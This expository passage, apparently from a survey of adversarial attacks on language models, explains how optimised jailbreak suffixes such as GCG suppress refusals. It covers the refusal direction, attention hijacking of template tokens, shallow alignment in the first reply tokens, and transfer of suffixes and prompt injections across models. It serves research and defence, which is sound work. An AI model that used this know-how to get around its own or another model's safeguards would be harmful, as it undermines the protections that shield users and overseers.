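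Researchers can also look for meaning in a string by changing one token. In one of Rakotonirina and colleagues' nonsense strings, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The rest of the string kept its effect, and the new token contributed its own meaning, much as in an ordinary sentence. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one just 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

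LM Babel strings fall somewhere in between, because each produces one fixed sentence and the model supplies much of it. Cherepanova and Zou searched for strings that would make Llama 2 7B produce each of 60 sentences about Harry Potter. They succeeded for 66% of the sentences, but for only 36% on a copy of the model that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The strings therefore seem to rely partly on what the model learned in training, since strings that spelled out the sentences in full should have worked about as well on both models.

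The same study found that toxic sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 55% for toxic sentences and between 20% and 40% for the three harmless collections. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training doesn't extend to such unusual prompts, though the toxic sentences were also among the more predictable texts, and predictable texts are easier to produce.

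A suffix that suppresses refusals needs to convey less than any of these strings. The request comes before it in plain English, so the suffix doesn't have to describe the task and may only have to make a refusal less likely.

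## What an adversarial suffix does inside the model

A suffix that suppresses refusals could work in at least two ways. It could weaken the model's internal representation of the request as harmful, or it could leave that representation intact but stop it from causing a refusal. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the model's activations to tell which occurs.

### Activations and attention

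At each token position, a model keeps a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The list starts as the token's embedding, and every layer of the model adds two updates to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. One update comes from attention, the only part of the layer that can carry information from one position to another. The other comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

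An attention layer contains several heads. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Because information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, a suffix can't change the activations at the tokens of the request before it.

The model computes the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last token of the chat template. A suffix can change that first token only through attention, either directly or through the template tokens in between. The template tokens also seem to matter for safety in general. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless conversations much more clearly than activations at the reply tokens do.

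### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference between the average activations:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}}\mathbf{x}\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\mathbf{x}.$$

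Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one template position after the request, in one layer. They computed $\mathbf{r}$ for every such position and layer, then chose as the refusal direction the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests without changing much else. The dot product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ divided by its length, measures how strongly an activation expresses this direction.

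As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction, and the average harmless one scores 1.4.

To test whether this difference between two averages affects what a model does, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the part of every activation along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the models refused harmful requests much less often. When they added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

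### A suffix lowers the refusal signal

The same study examined one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations for unchanged requests pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The random suffix made little difference, so adding tokens alone doesn't explain the effect.

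Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. These heads attended mostly to the request when it had no suffix. Adding the adversarial suffix shifted much of that attention to the suffix and sharply reduced the heads' output along the refusal direction.

This would make sense if the request's tokens supply the refusal signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tokens of a harmful request contribute 10 units along the refusal direction and all other tokens contribute none. An attention head that gives the request 70% of its weight outputs 7 units. If adding a suffix reduces that share to 20%, the head outputs 2 units, even though the request's own activations haven't changed.

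The researchers only observed the shift in attention. They didn't test whether restoring the heads' attention to the request would bring back refusals, and they note that studying one suffix on one model can't give a full explanation.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested the refusal signal more broadly in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests on three models. The attacks were GCG, the genetic search AutoDAN, a method in which a language model rewrites the request, and a set of hand-written prompts. For the prompts that succeeded, they computed the average change in activations that each attack caused. In all but the earliest layers, the change pointed away from refusal much more than chance would explain.

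When activity along the refusal direction was held at its average for unmodified harmful requests, the previously successful attacks almost completely stopped working, and the quality of the models' writing didn't suffer. The attacks may do more than lower the refusal signal, however, since a strong enough signal also stops a model from answering harmless questions, such as ones about yoga.

### Measuring what reaches the last template token

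In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied attention with far more suffixes. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B, optimizing for a single request each time, and added suffixes from intermediate steps for a total of 1,200. Combining these with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. They counted an attack as successful if StrongREJECT's trained grader gave the response a score of at least 0.65.

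Although GCG fitted each suffix to a single request, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to know what the better suffixes had in common.

They measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a head may give a token a large weight and still take very little from it. In each layer, the attention output $\mathbf{y}$ is a sum of contributions $\mathbf{y}_i$, one from each position $i$. The dominance score of a part of the prompt $T$, such as the suffix, is

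$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{y}_i\big)\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (1, 0) and the rest of the prompt (0, 1), again with invented numbers. The total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.7, the request 0.2 and the rest 0.1.

The researchers compared GCG's suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, and forceful instructions to comply. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG's suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the others, and the request contributed very little. The researchers call this hijacking. Not every attack produces such a large contribution, since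 the hand-written instructions to comply were also designed to overcome refusals.

The suffixes' dominance rose during the GCG search, even though GCG's loss has no attention term. Increasing the suffix's contribution to the last template tokens is apparently an effective way to make the target opening likely, so lowering the loss was enough to increase dominance.

### Cutting the link and copying its effect

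High dominance in successful attacks could be a side effect. Strange tokens might attract attention because they are strange, while the suffix suppresses refusals in some other way. A correlation can't rule this out, however many prompts it covers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that only read a model's activations from methods that replace them. Ben-Tov and colleagues used two interventions that replace activations.

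The first experiment, called attention knockout, used 1,000 successful prompts and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens that follow it, in every layer. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and later tokens could still take information directly from the suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the reply's affirmative opening instead made attacks fail only occasionally, so general damage to attention doesn't explain the result.

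The attacks on the blocked model still failed almost every time when the researchers forced its reply to begin with various tokens, including spaces, random punctuation and an agreeable word. This suggests that the loss of an agreeable first word was not the only reason the attacks failed.

In the second intervention, activation patching, the researchers instead tried to make failed attacks succeed. They made 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that didn't. They ran the failed prompt but replaced the attention output at its template tokens with the output recorded from the successful one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply as well raised the success rate slightly further.

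Each experiment changes one thing and keeps the prompt fixed, so any difference in the reply must come from that change. Knockout shows that the attacks depend on the link from the suffix to the template tokens. Patching shows that what those tokens receive from a working suffix is usually enough for the attack to succeed, even when the prompt contains a suffix that doesn't work. If dominance were only a side effect of strange tokens, neither intervention should have changed the outcome so often.

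Patching copies the total attention output, which includes contributions from the request, the suffix and the template. But the two prompts differ only in their suffixes, and the activations at the request's tokens are identical in both. Any difference in the copied output must therefore come from the suffix, either through what it contributes or through the attention weight it takes from other tokens. The experiment can't show which matters more.

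### Why some suffixes work on more requests

If this link is what makes a suffix work, suffixes with higher dominance might be more universal, meaning they work on more unseen requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance over a set of requests and compared it with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix succeeded. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where it was strongest, and there was no correlation in the first and last layers. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached 0.62 in layer 21.

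More dominant suffixes also scored higher when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused, so the relationship doesn't exist only because they measured suffixes on successful attacks. A suffix can therefore have a strong effect on the last template token and still fail on a particular request.

A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, but the most universal suffixes all had high dominance. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range of 0.47 to 0.62 suggests, because many suffixes came from different steps of the same GCG run and so weren't independent.

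Ben-Tov and colleagues also used these findings to strengthen GCG, and they found that weakening the suffix's dominance works as a defence.

### From attention to refusal

The attention results are consistent with the refusal-direction results. When a suffix is added, the last template tokens get much of their information from it and less from the request, and the signal that would have triggered a refusal weakens. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports this drop in attention to the harmful request across several models and attack methods.

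Only the study of one suffix on Qwen 1.8B measured both parts of this account in the same prompts. The dominance score covers everything that attention adds at the last template token, and refusal is only part of that. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the question of which directions the suffix strengthens or weakens to later work.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of 1,036 directions. They found each one by averaging a model's activations on stories about a concept, such as honesty, and subtracting the average for stories about its opposite. GCG attacks shifted activations along directions related to safety. Pushing the activations back reduced harmful replies without causing more refusals of harmless requests. The models had eight or nine billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to the smallest chat models.

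A model may still represent a request as harmful even when a suffix weakens its refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which seems to conflict with their own result. Both findings could hold if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found a harmfulness direction at the request's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Because a suffix comes between the request and the template tokens, it could weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact.

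Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found separate sets of features for harm and refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as violence or refusal. The researchers looked for features that affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B across seven categories of harm. They treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and those specific to only some as harm features.

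The table shows how much each change reduced the activity of the refusal features:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Reversing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Adding a readable adversarial suffix | 72% | 35% |
| Disguising the request, where the model then complied | 73% | 40% |
| Disguising the request, where the model still refused | 18% | 10% |

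The first two rows suggest that the harm features help activate the refusal features. In the last two rows, disguised requests that succeeded reduced refusal activity about four times as much as those that failed. Successful disguised requests also reduced harm-feature activity, by 49% on Gemma but only 10% on Llama, so Llama could comply while its harm features stayed mostly active.

Yeo and colleagues also added a suffix one token at a time. In one example on Gemma, refusal activity dropped sharply, mostly because of a single word that presented the request as fiction. Once that word was added, reversing the harm features had much less effect, which would be expected if the suffix had already blocked most of their influence.

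These suffixes were readable and came from the dataset that accompanied GASP. Yeo and colleagues say that GCG didn't work on either model. Ben-Tov and colleagues got GCG to work on both model families, but their ordinary single-request suffixes succeeded on average on only 11% of requests to Gemma2-2B and 2% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Success rates that low could easily look like failure in a smaller test.

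The sparse-autoencoder results aren't fully independent evidence for the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues first limited their search to the features most closely aligned with that direction, so a suffix that weakens the direction should also weaken those features. The method is also disputed. Scherbakov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders failed to recover a model's true features and did worse than simpler methods.

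Attention may be only part of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) finds that the effect of a GCG suffix begins in the feed-forward layers of small classifiers that screen prompts for safety.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which helps to explain how a suffix can change the whole reply through a few template tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models. They gave both versions harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after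 that.

The chat models' refusals also nearly always opened with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

These openings can prevent most harmful replies even in a model with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins by declining usually goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the opening of its replies.

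Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might stop there. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In preference training, the model is graded on its own replies, and once almost all of these open with a refusal, training has almost no chance to correct what would follow a harmful opening.

In the reverse test, the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer. As expected, the rate at which the chat models continued it rose with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to over 50%. GCG's affirmative target strings exploit the same weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens.

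A suffix does more than make the affirmative opening likely. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that even when the opening was already supplied, attacks succeeded more often with GCG's suffixes than with filler suffixes. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, for most suffixes more than 60% of these successful attacks failed. The activations at the template tokens must therefore affect later parts of the reply too. This may help explain Zhu and colleagues' finding that a low loss on the opening often led to a useless answer, since two suffixes can make the same opening equally likely but produce different activations.

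Supplying the opening of a reply can also defeat a refusal without weakening the harm signal in the model's activations. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), four models complied with harmful requests when given an affirmative opening to continue, but a classifier still detected the harm in their activations as well as it did for requests they refused. Suffixes and supplied openings may produce similar replies through partly different mechanisms, so evidence about one shouldn't automatically count as evidence about the other.

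### One direction or several

Most of the suffix experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the nonsense suffixes came from GCG. Other searches may find strings that work differently. Attacks can vary in this way, since GCG's suffixes have much greater dominance than hand-written instructions.

The refusal direction may also be too simple a description of how models refuse. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap by what that system prompt says. They also caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, since harmful requests and refusals nearly always occur together in the data they used to find it.

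Later work has found refusals that depend on several directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with eight billion parameters or more. Removing three or five directions worked better. In the 2024 result, by contrast, one direction was enough for models with up to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models are newer and can reason at length before answering, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

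The number of refusal directions in a model may depend on how developers train it to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. The uniform openings that Qi and colleagues counted in Llama 2 and Gemma may partly explain why a single direction described older models so well.

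If a model has several refusal directions, measuring only one could give the wrong idea of what a suffix does. The suffix might greatly reduce activity along that direction while the others still produce a refusal, or it might succeed by weakening unmeasured directions. Both the Qwen 1.8B experiments and the four-attack comparison tracked a single direction, so they can't rule out either possibility in larger models.

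## When a string works on another model

A search fits a string to particular requests and a particular model, but the string may still work on other requests or another model. Universality is the share of unseen requests on which the string works in the same model. Transfer means the string works on a model the search did not use. Many experiments change the requests and the model at once, so a low success rate doesn't show which change caused it.

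### New requests to the same model

Zou and colleagues' suffix for Llama 2, optimised on 25 requests, worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Even a suffix optimised on one request can work on many. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes 50 suffixes for Llama 2, each made for a single request. The best worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. A typical single-request suffix can do far worse. Ben-Tov and colleagues' single-request suffixes had an average success rate of 11% on Gemma2-2B.

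The rate was much higher on Mistral-7B, a model with weaker refusals. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that suffixes made for one request to Mistral worked on 51.3% of unrelated requests. The rate hardly varied with the topic of either request or with how low a loss the search had reached. But Mistral-7B often complies without any suffix, as it did in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, so the suffixes may explain only part of the rate.

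Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, optimised suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 new ones from the same collection. On four models whose only training in refusal was imitating example answers, the suffixes worked even better on the new requests than on the original ones. They also worked on requests from other collections, including hate speech and controversial topics, though noticeably less well on one of the four models. The requests were all similar in length, and many were similar in style, so the suffixes might work less often on longer or differently worded requests.

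### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes, each on 25 requests. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, starting from different random seeds, and the third on both Vicuna models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. Those commercial models are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

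| Share of requests that succeeded | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Best of several | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

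The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or the long string made by joining them, worked on it. The resulting rate depends on how much the strings' successes overlap. Suppose each of four strings works on 30% of requests. If they all work on the same requests, the combined rate is also 30%. If their successes are independent, it is $1-0.7^4$, or 76%.

The GPT-4 figures suggest that the strings often worked on the same requests. If successes were independent, the three single rates in the table (34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%) would already give a combined rate of 65%, but all four strings together reached only 46.9%.

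Someone who can recognise a useful reply can try four strings, so the best-of-several rate describes a real risk, but it doesn't measure how reliable any one string is. The PaLM-2 column uses an even looser standard, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. At the low end, the 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight requests out of 388.

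Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse. In the first half of the run on four models, the loss fell quickly and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and that success began to fall. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to the source models, the ones used in the search.

GCG computes the loss only on the source models, so the loss doesn't show whether a swap is generally useful or exploits a quirk of those models. In an invented example, an early swap lowers the loss by 0.5 on the source models and by 0.4 on a model outside the search. Later, when few swaps like the early one are left, GCG may accept one that lowers the source loss by 0.02 but raises the other model's loss by 0.05. A long series of these later swaps keeps lowering the source loss while making the string less effective on the other model.

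### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 recipe on 13 open models and found poor, inconsistent transfer. They tested each suffix on the same 25 requests used to optimise it, so only the model changed. Their measure was the increase in harmful replies,

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max(0,\ \text{ASR with suffix}-\text{ASR without suffix}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful text, judged the replies. This removes the requests that a model would have answered anyway. They also averaged over three suffixes instead of counting the best.

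Suffixes made on the Vicuna models transferred to some others, such as Koala-7B and Guanaco-7B, but had almost no effect on the six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, which had all undergone preference training for safety. Suffixes from BEAST and AutoDAN transferred just as inconsistently.

The different result comes mostly from the choice of models. When Meade and colleagues copied the 2023 set-up more closely, with phrase matching and the best of three suffixes, they got rates similar to those of Zou and colleagues on Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. On Llama 2 7B, which was missing from the original transfer results, they got no transfer. Their main searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023, and the extra steps may have reduced transfer. But the closer replication also stopped at 500 steps, so search length can't explain the failure on Llama 2.

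Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B did not work on Llama 2 13B either, and those made on 13B did not work on 7B. That is surprising for two sizes of the same model, but GCG had found few effective suffixes to transfer. Suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both sizes together, two had no effect on either model.

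Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG seldom finds transferable suffixes for such models, not that none exist. The 50 single-request suffixes for Llama 2 support this distinction. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that the set included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. An average over three suffixes can differ greatly from the best of 50, even if the searches are equally good. Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo were also easier targets than Llama 2.

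Other measurements fall in between. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama 2, and that transferred GCG attacks succeeded on 15.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 17% to GPT-4. The paper treats the higher transfer rates as evidence of weaknesses that many models share. However, GPT-4 complied with 8% of requests without a suffix in the 2023 tests, so part of the 17% may not be due to the suffixes.

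### Prompt injection on newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested transfer to more recent models on a different task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow it instead of the user's instructions. The researchers placed 15 optimised tokens on either side of a plainly worded instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action in a simulated workplace, which software could check without a judge model.

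They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and chose 20 combinations of user task and attack that had worked on it at least some of the time. They then tried the same strings on seven other models. The "universal" strings were optimised on 18 combinations of tasks at once.

| Target model | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
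| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The universal strings did worse than the single-task strings on Qwen3-4B but better on every larger Qwen model. This may be because a string fitted to many tasks relies less on the quirks of one model, which would be consistent with the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw.

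The optimised tokens may not account for all of the success within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in one of the four simulated settings and 20% in another, but almost never in the other two. The larger models might also have followed some of the instructions without the tokens.

Differences between the models only partly explain the low rates on GPT-5, which was also hard to attack directly. When Hofer and colleagues ran a search against GPT-5 itself, using a language model to write injections in plain English, the best success rate was 4.7%.

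These percentages aren't comparable with the 2023 ones. Making an agent perform an action is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse, and checking whether the action happened is a stricter test than having a person judge whether the model made a reasonable attempt. The commercial models in the table date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Recent papers often test older models. For example, the five models that Wertheizer and colleagues defended in 2026 include Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

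### Three measures of activations

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 3B and again on Llama 3.2 1B, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. For Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B, they used an existing collection with one suffix per request.

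All three of their measures use the refusal direction, here scaled to length 1 and written $\hat{\mathbf r}$. Let $\mathbf a_i$ be the model's activation at the end of request $i$ without a suffix, and $\mathbf a_{ij}$ the activation with suffix $j$ added. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request alone expresses refusal:

$$s_i=\mathbf a_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf r}.$$

Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers that signal:

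$$\Delta_{ij}=\mathbf a_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf r}-\mathbf a_{ij}\cdot\hat{\mathbf r}.$$

Orthogonal shift is the size of the remaining change, at right angles to the refusal direction:

$$\delta_{ij}=\big\lVert(\mathbf a_{ij}-\mathbf a_i)+\Delta_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf r}\big\rVert.$$

Suppose $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a suffix moves the activation from (4, 5) to (1, 4). The refusal connectivity is 6.4. With the suffix, the signal falls to 3.8, so the push is 2.6. The activation moves $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$ in total, so the orthogonal shift is $\sqrt{10-2.6^2}=1.8$.

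The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three measures together. A positive number in the table means success becomes more likely as the measure rises.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.43 | −0.30 | −1.37 | −0.22 (not significant) | −1.43 |
| Suffix push | 2.46 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
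| Orthogonal shift | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

For Llama 3.2, the 0.88 means that a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4, if the other measures are average. A 10% success rate would rise to about 21%.

When suffixes are tested on their own model, suffix push is the strongest predictor of success for Qwen, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2. Refusal connectivity has the larger effect for Vicuna and when Llama 3.2's suffixes are tested on Qwen. When the researchers tested each measure separately, push had almost no association with success on Vicuna. The fit was also loose, at 0.28 for Qwen and 0.07 for Vicuna on a scale from 0 to 1.

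To test whether these associations are causal, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded a larger push. The average success rate over 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. In a smaller test, rewarding a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. In both cases, too much weight on the new term made the suffixes less successful than those found with the original loss. The gains are small and come from the best of six settings, but they suggest that a larger push and a larger orthogonal shift help suffixes succeed.

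The similarity of two requests, by contrast, only weakly predicts whether a suffix made for one will work on the other. The largest effect was on Vicuna, where an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. On Llama 2, one measure of similarity had a slightly negative effect. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These results would make sense if a suffix acts mainly on refusal, which is common to all harmful requests, and depends little on the request's topic.

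Of the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 was harder to attack, and suffixes made on it worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on it. A suffix that overcomes strong refusals may easily overcome weak ones. But Qwen was easier to attack in general, which might explain the difference better than anything about the suffixes. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes made on Llama 3 8B transferred better to other kinds of model than suffixes made on two other open models. Still, making suffixes on a model that is hard to attack doesn't guarantee good transfer, since Meade and colleagues' suffixes for preference-trained models rarely worked on any model.

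### Fragile features and overlapping training data

One explanation of transfer comes from research on images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models learn many patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can disrupt. They called these non-robust features. For example, a program that sorts news stories might learn that stories naming a certain press agency are usually foreign news. Anyone could exploit this pattern by adding the agency's name to a story about football. A second program trained on similar stories would probably learn the same pattern, so the same trick would fool it too.

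If this is why suffixes transfer, the models' training data should matter more than their architecture. Suffixes transfer between models that split text into tokens differently, such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which fits this prediction. Kervadec and colleagues showed that AutoPrompt's search needed a trained network to find useful nonsense strings, which also fits. This evidence is indirect because neither result identifies a specific feature that two models share.

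A related explanation is that the models were trained on much of the same text. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Vu and colleagues, which found that overlapping training data made models more similar and increased transfer between them. If so, transfer should be strongest within a model family, as Hofer and colleagues found with Qwen. The two Llama 2 models are a partial exception because strings didn't transfer between them, but GCG's results on the source models were too weak to make this a good test.

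A string can fail to transfer even between models that share nearly all their weights. In *Snare*, suffixes that worked on a model stopped working after the researchers added a small set of weights to it. They had trained those weights as a defence, so the result doesn't show what ordinary further training would do.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model on another's replies, a process called distillation. Vicuna was trained partly on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this was why suffixes found using Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Earlier work had found that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and one trained to imitate it than between independent models.

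If this explanation is right, Vicuna's suffixes should work best on GPT-3.5, the model it imitated. The best-of-several success rates seem to fit this, at 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but the better Vicuna-only suffix had almost the same rate on both, 34.3% and 34.5%. Subtracting each model's rate without a suffix leaves GPT-3.5 ahead by only about six points. PaLM-2's rate was 31.7%, but it had eight tries per prompt, so that figure is too high for a fair comparison.

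Zou and colleagues also made suffixes on Llama models already fine-tuned on Claude's replies. On average, these transferred better to a group of commercial models than suffixes made on the other source models. This also suggests that a source model's training matters, but an average over several targets doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

A more direct test is to train one model to imitate another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this with three models, each imitating a model from another family, such as Qwen 2.5 7B imitating Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each imitator on the other model's replies to 52,000 harmless requests, but on none of its replies to harmful ones. They also included some of the imitator's own refusals to keep it refusing harmful requests. After the training, attacks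 that worked on the imitator transferred better to the model it imitated, even when the attacks were optimised after the training.

This is good evidence that distillation can increase transfer, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. But we can't tell from it how much of the 2023 transfer came from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations.

A model trained to imitate another can also be much easier to attack than the original. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as reliably as the original, but GCG quickly found suffixes that overcame its refusals. The kind of training may not fully explain this, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model that the same researchers trained with preferences was as easy to attack as one that only imitated examples.

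### Similar representations

Perhaps two models respond to the same string because they organise text in similar ways internally. Angell and colleagues measured this by giving 20 open models 10,000 harmless prompts and listing, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

$$\frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}.$$

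If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, for example, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

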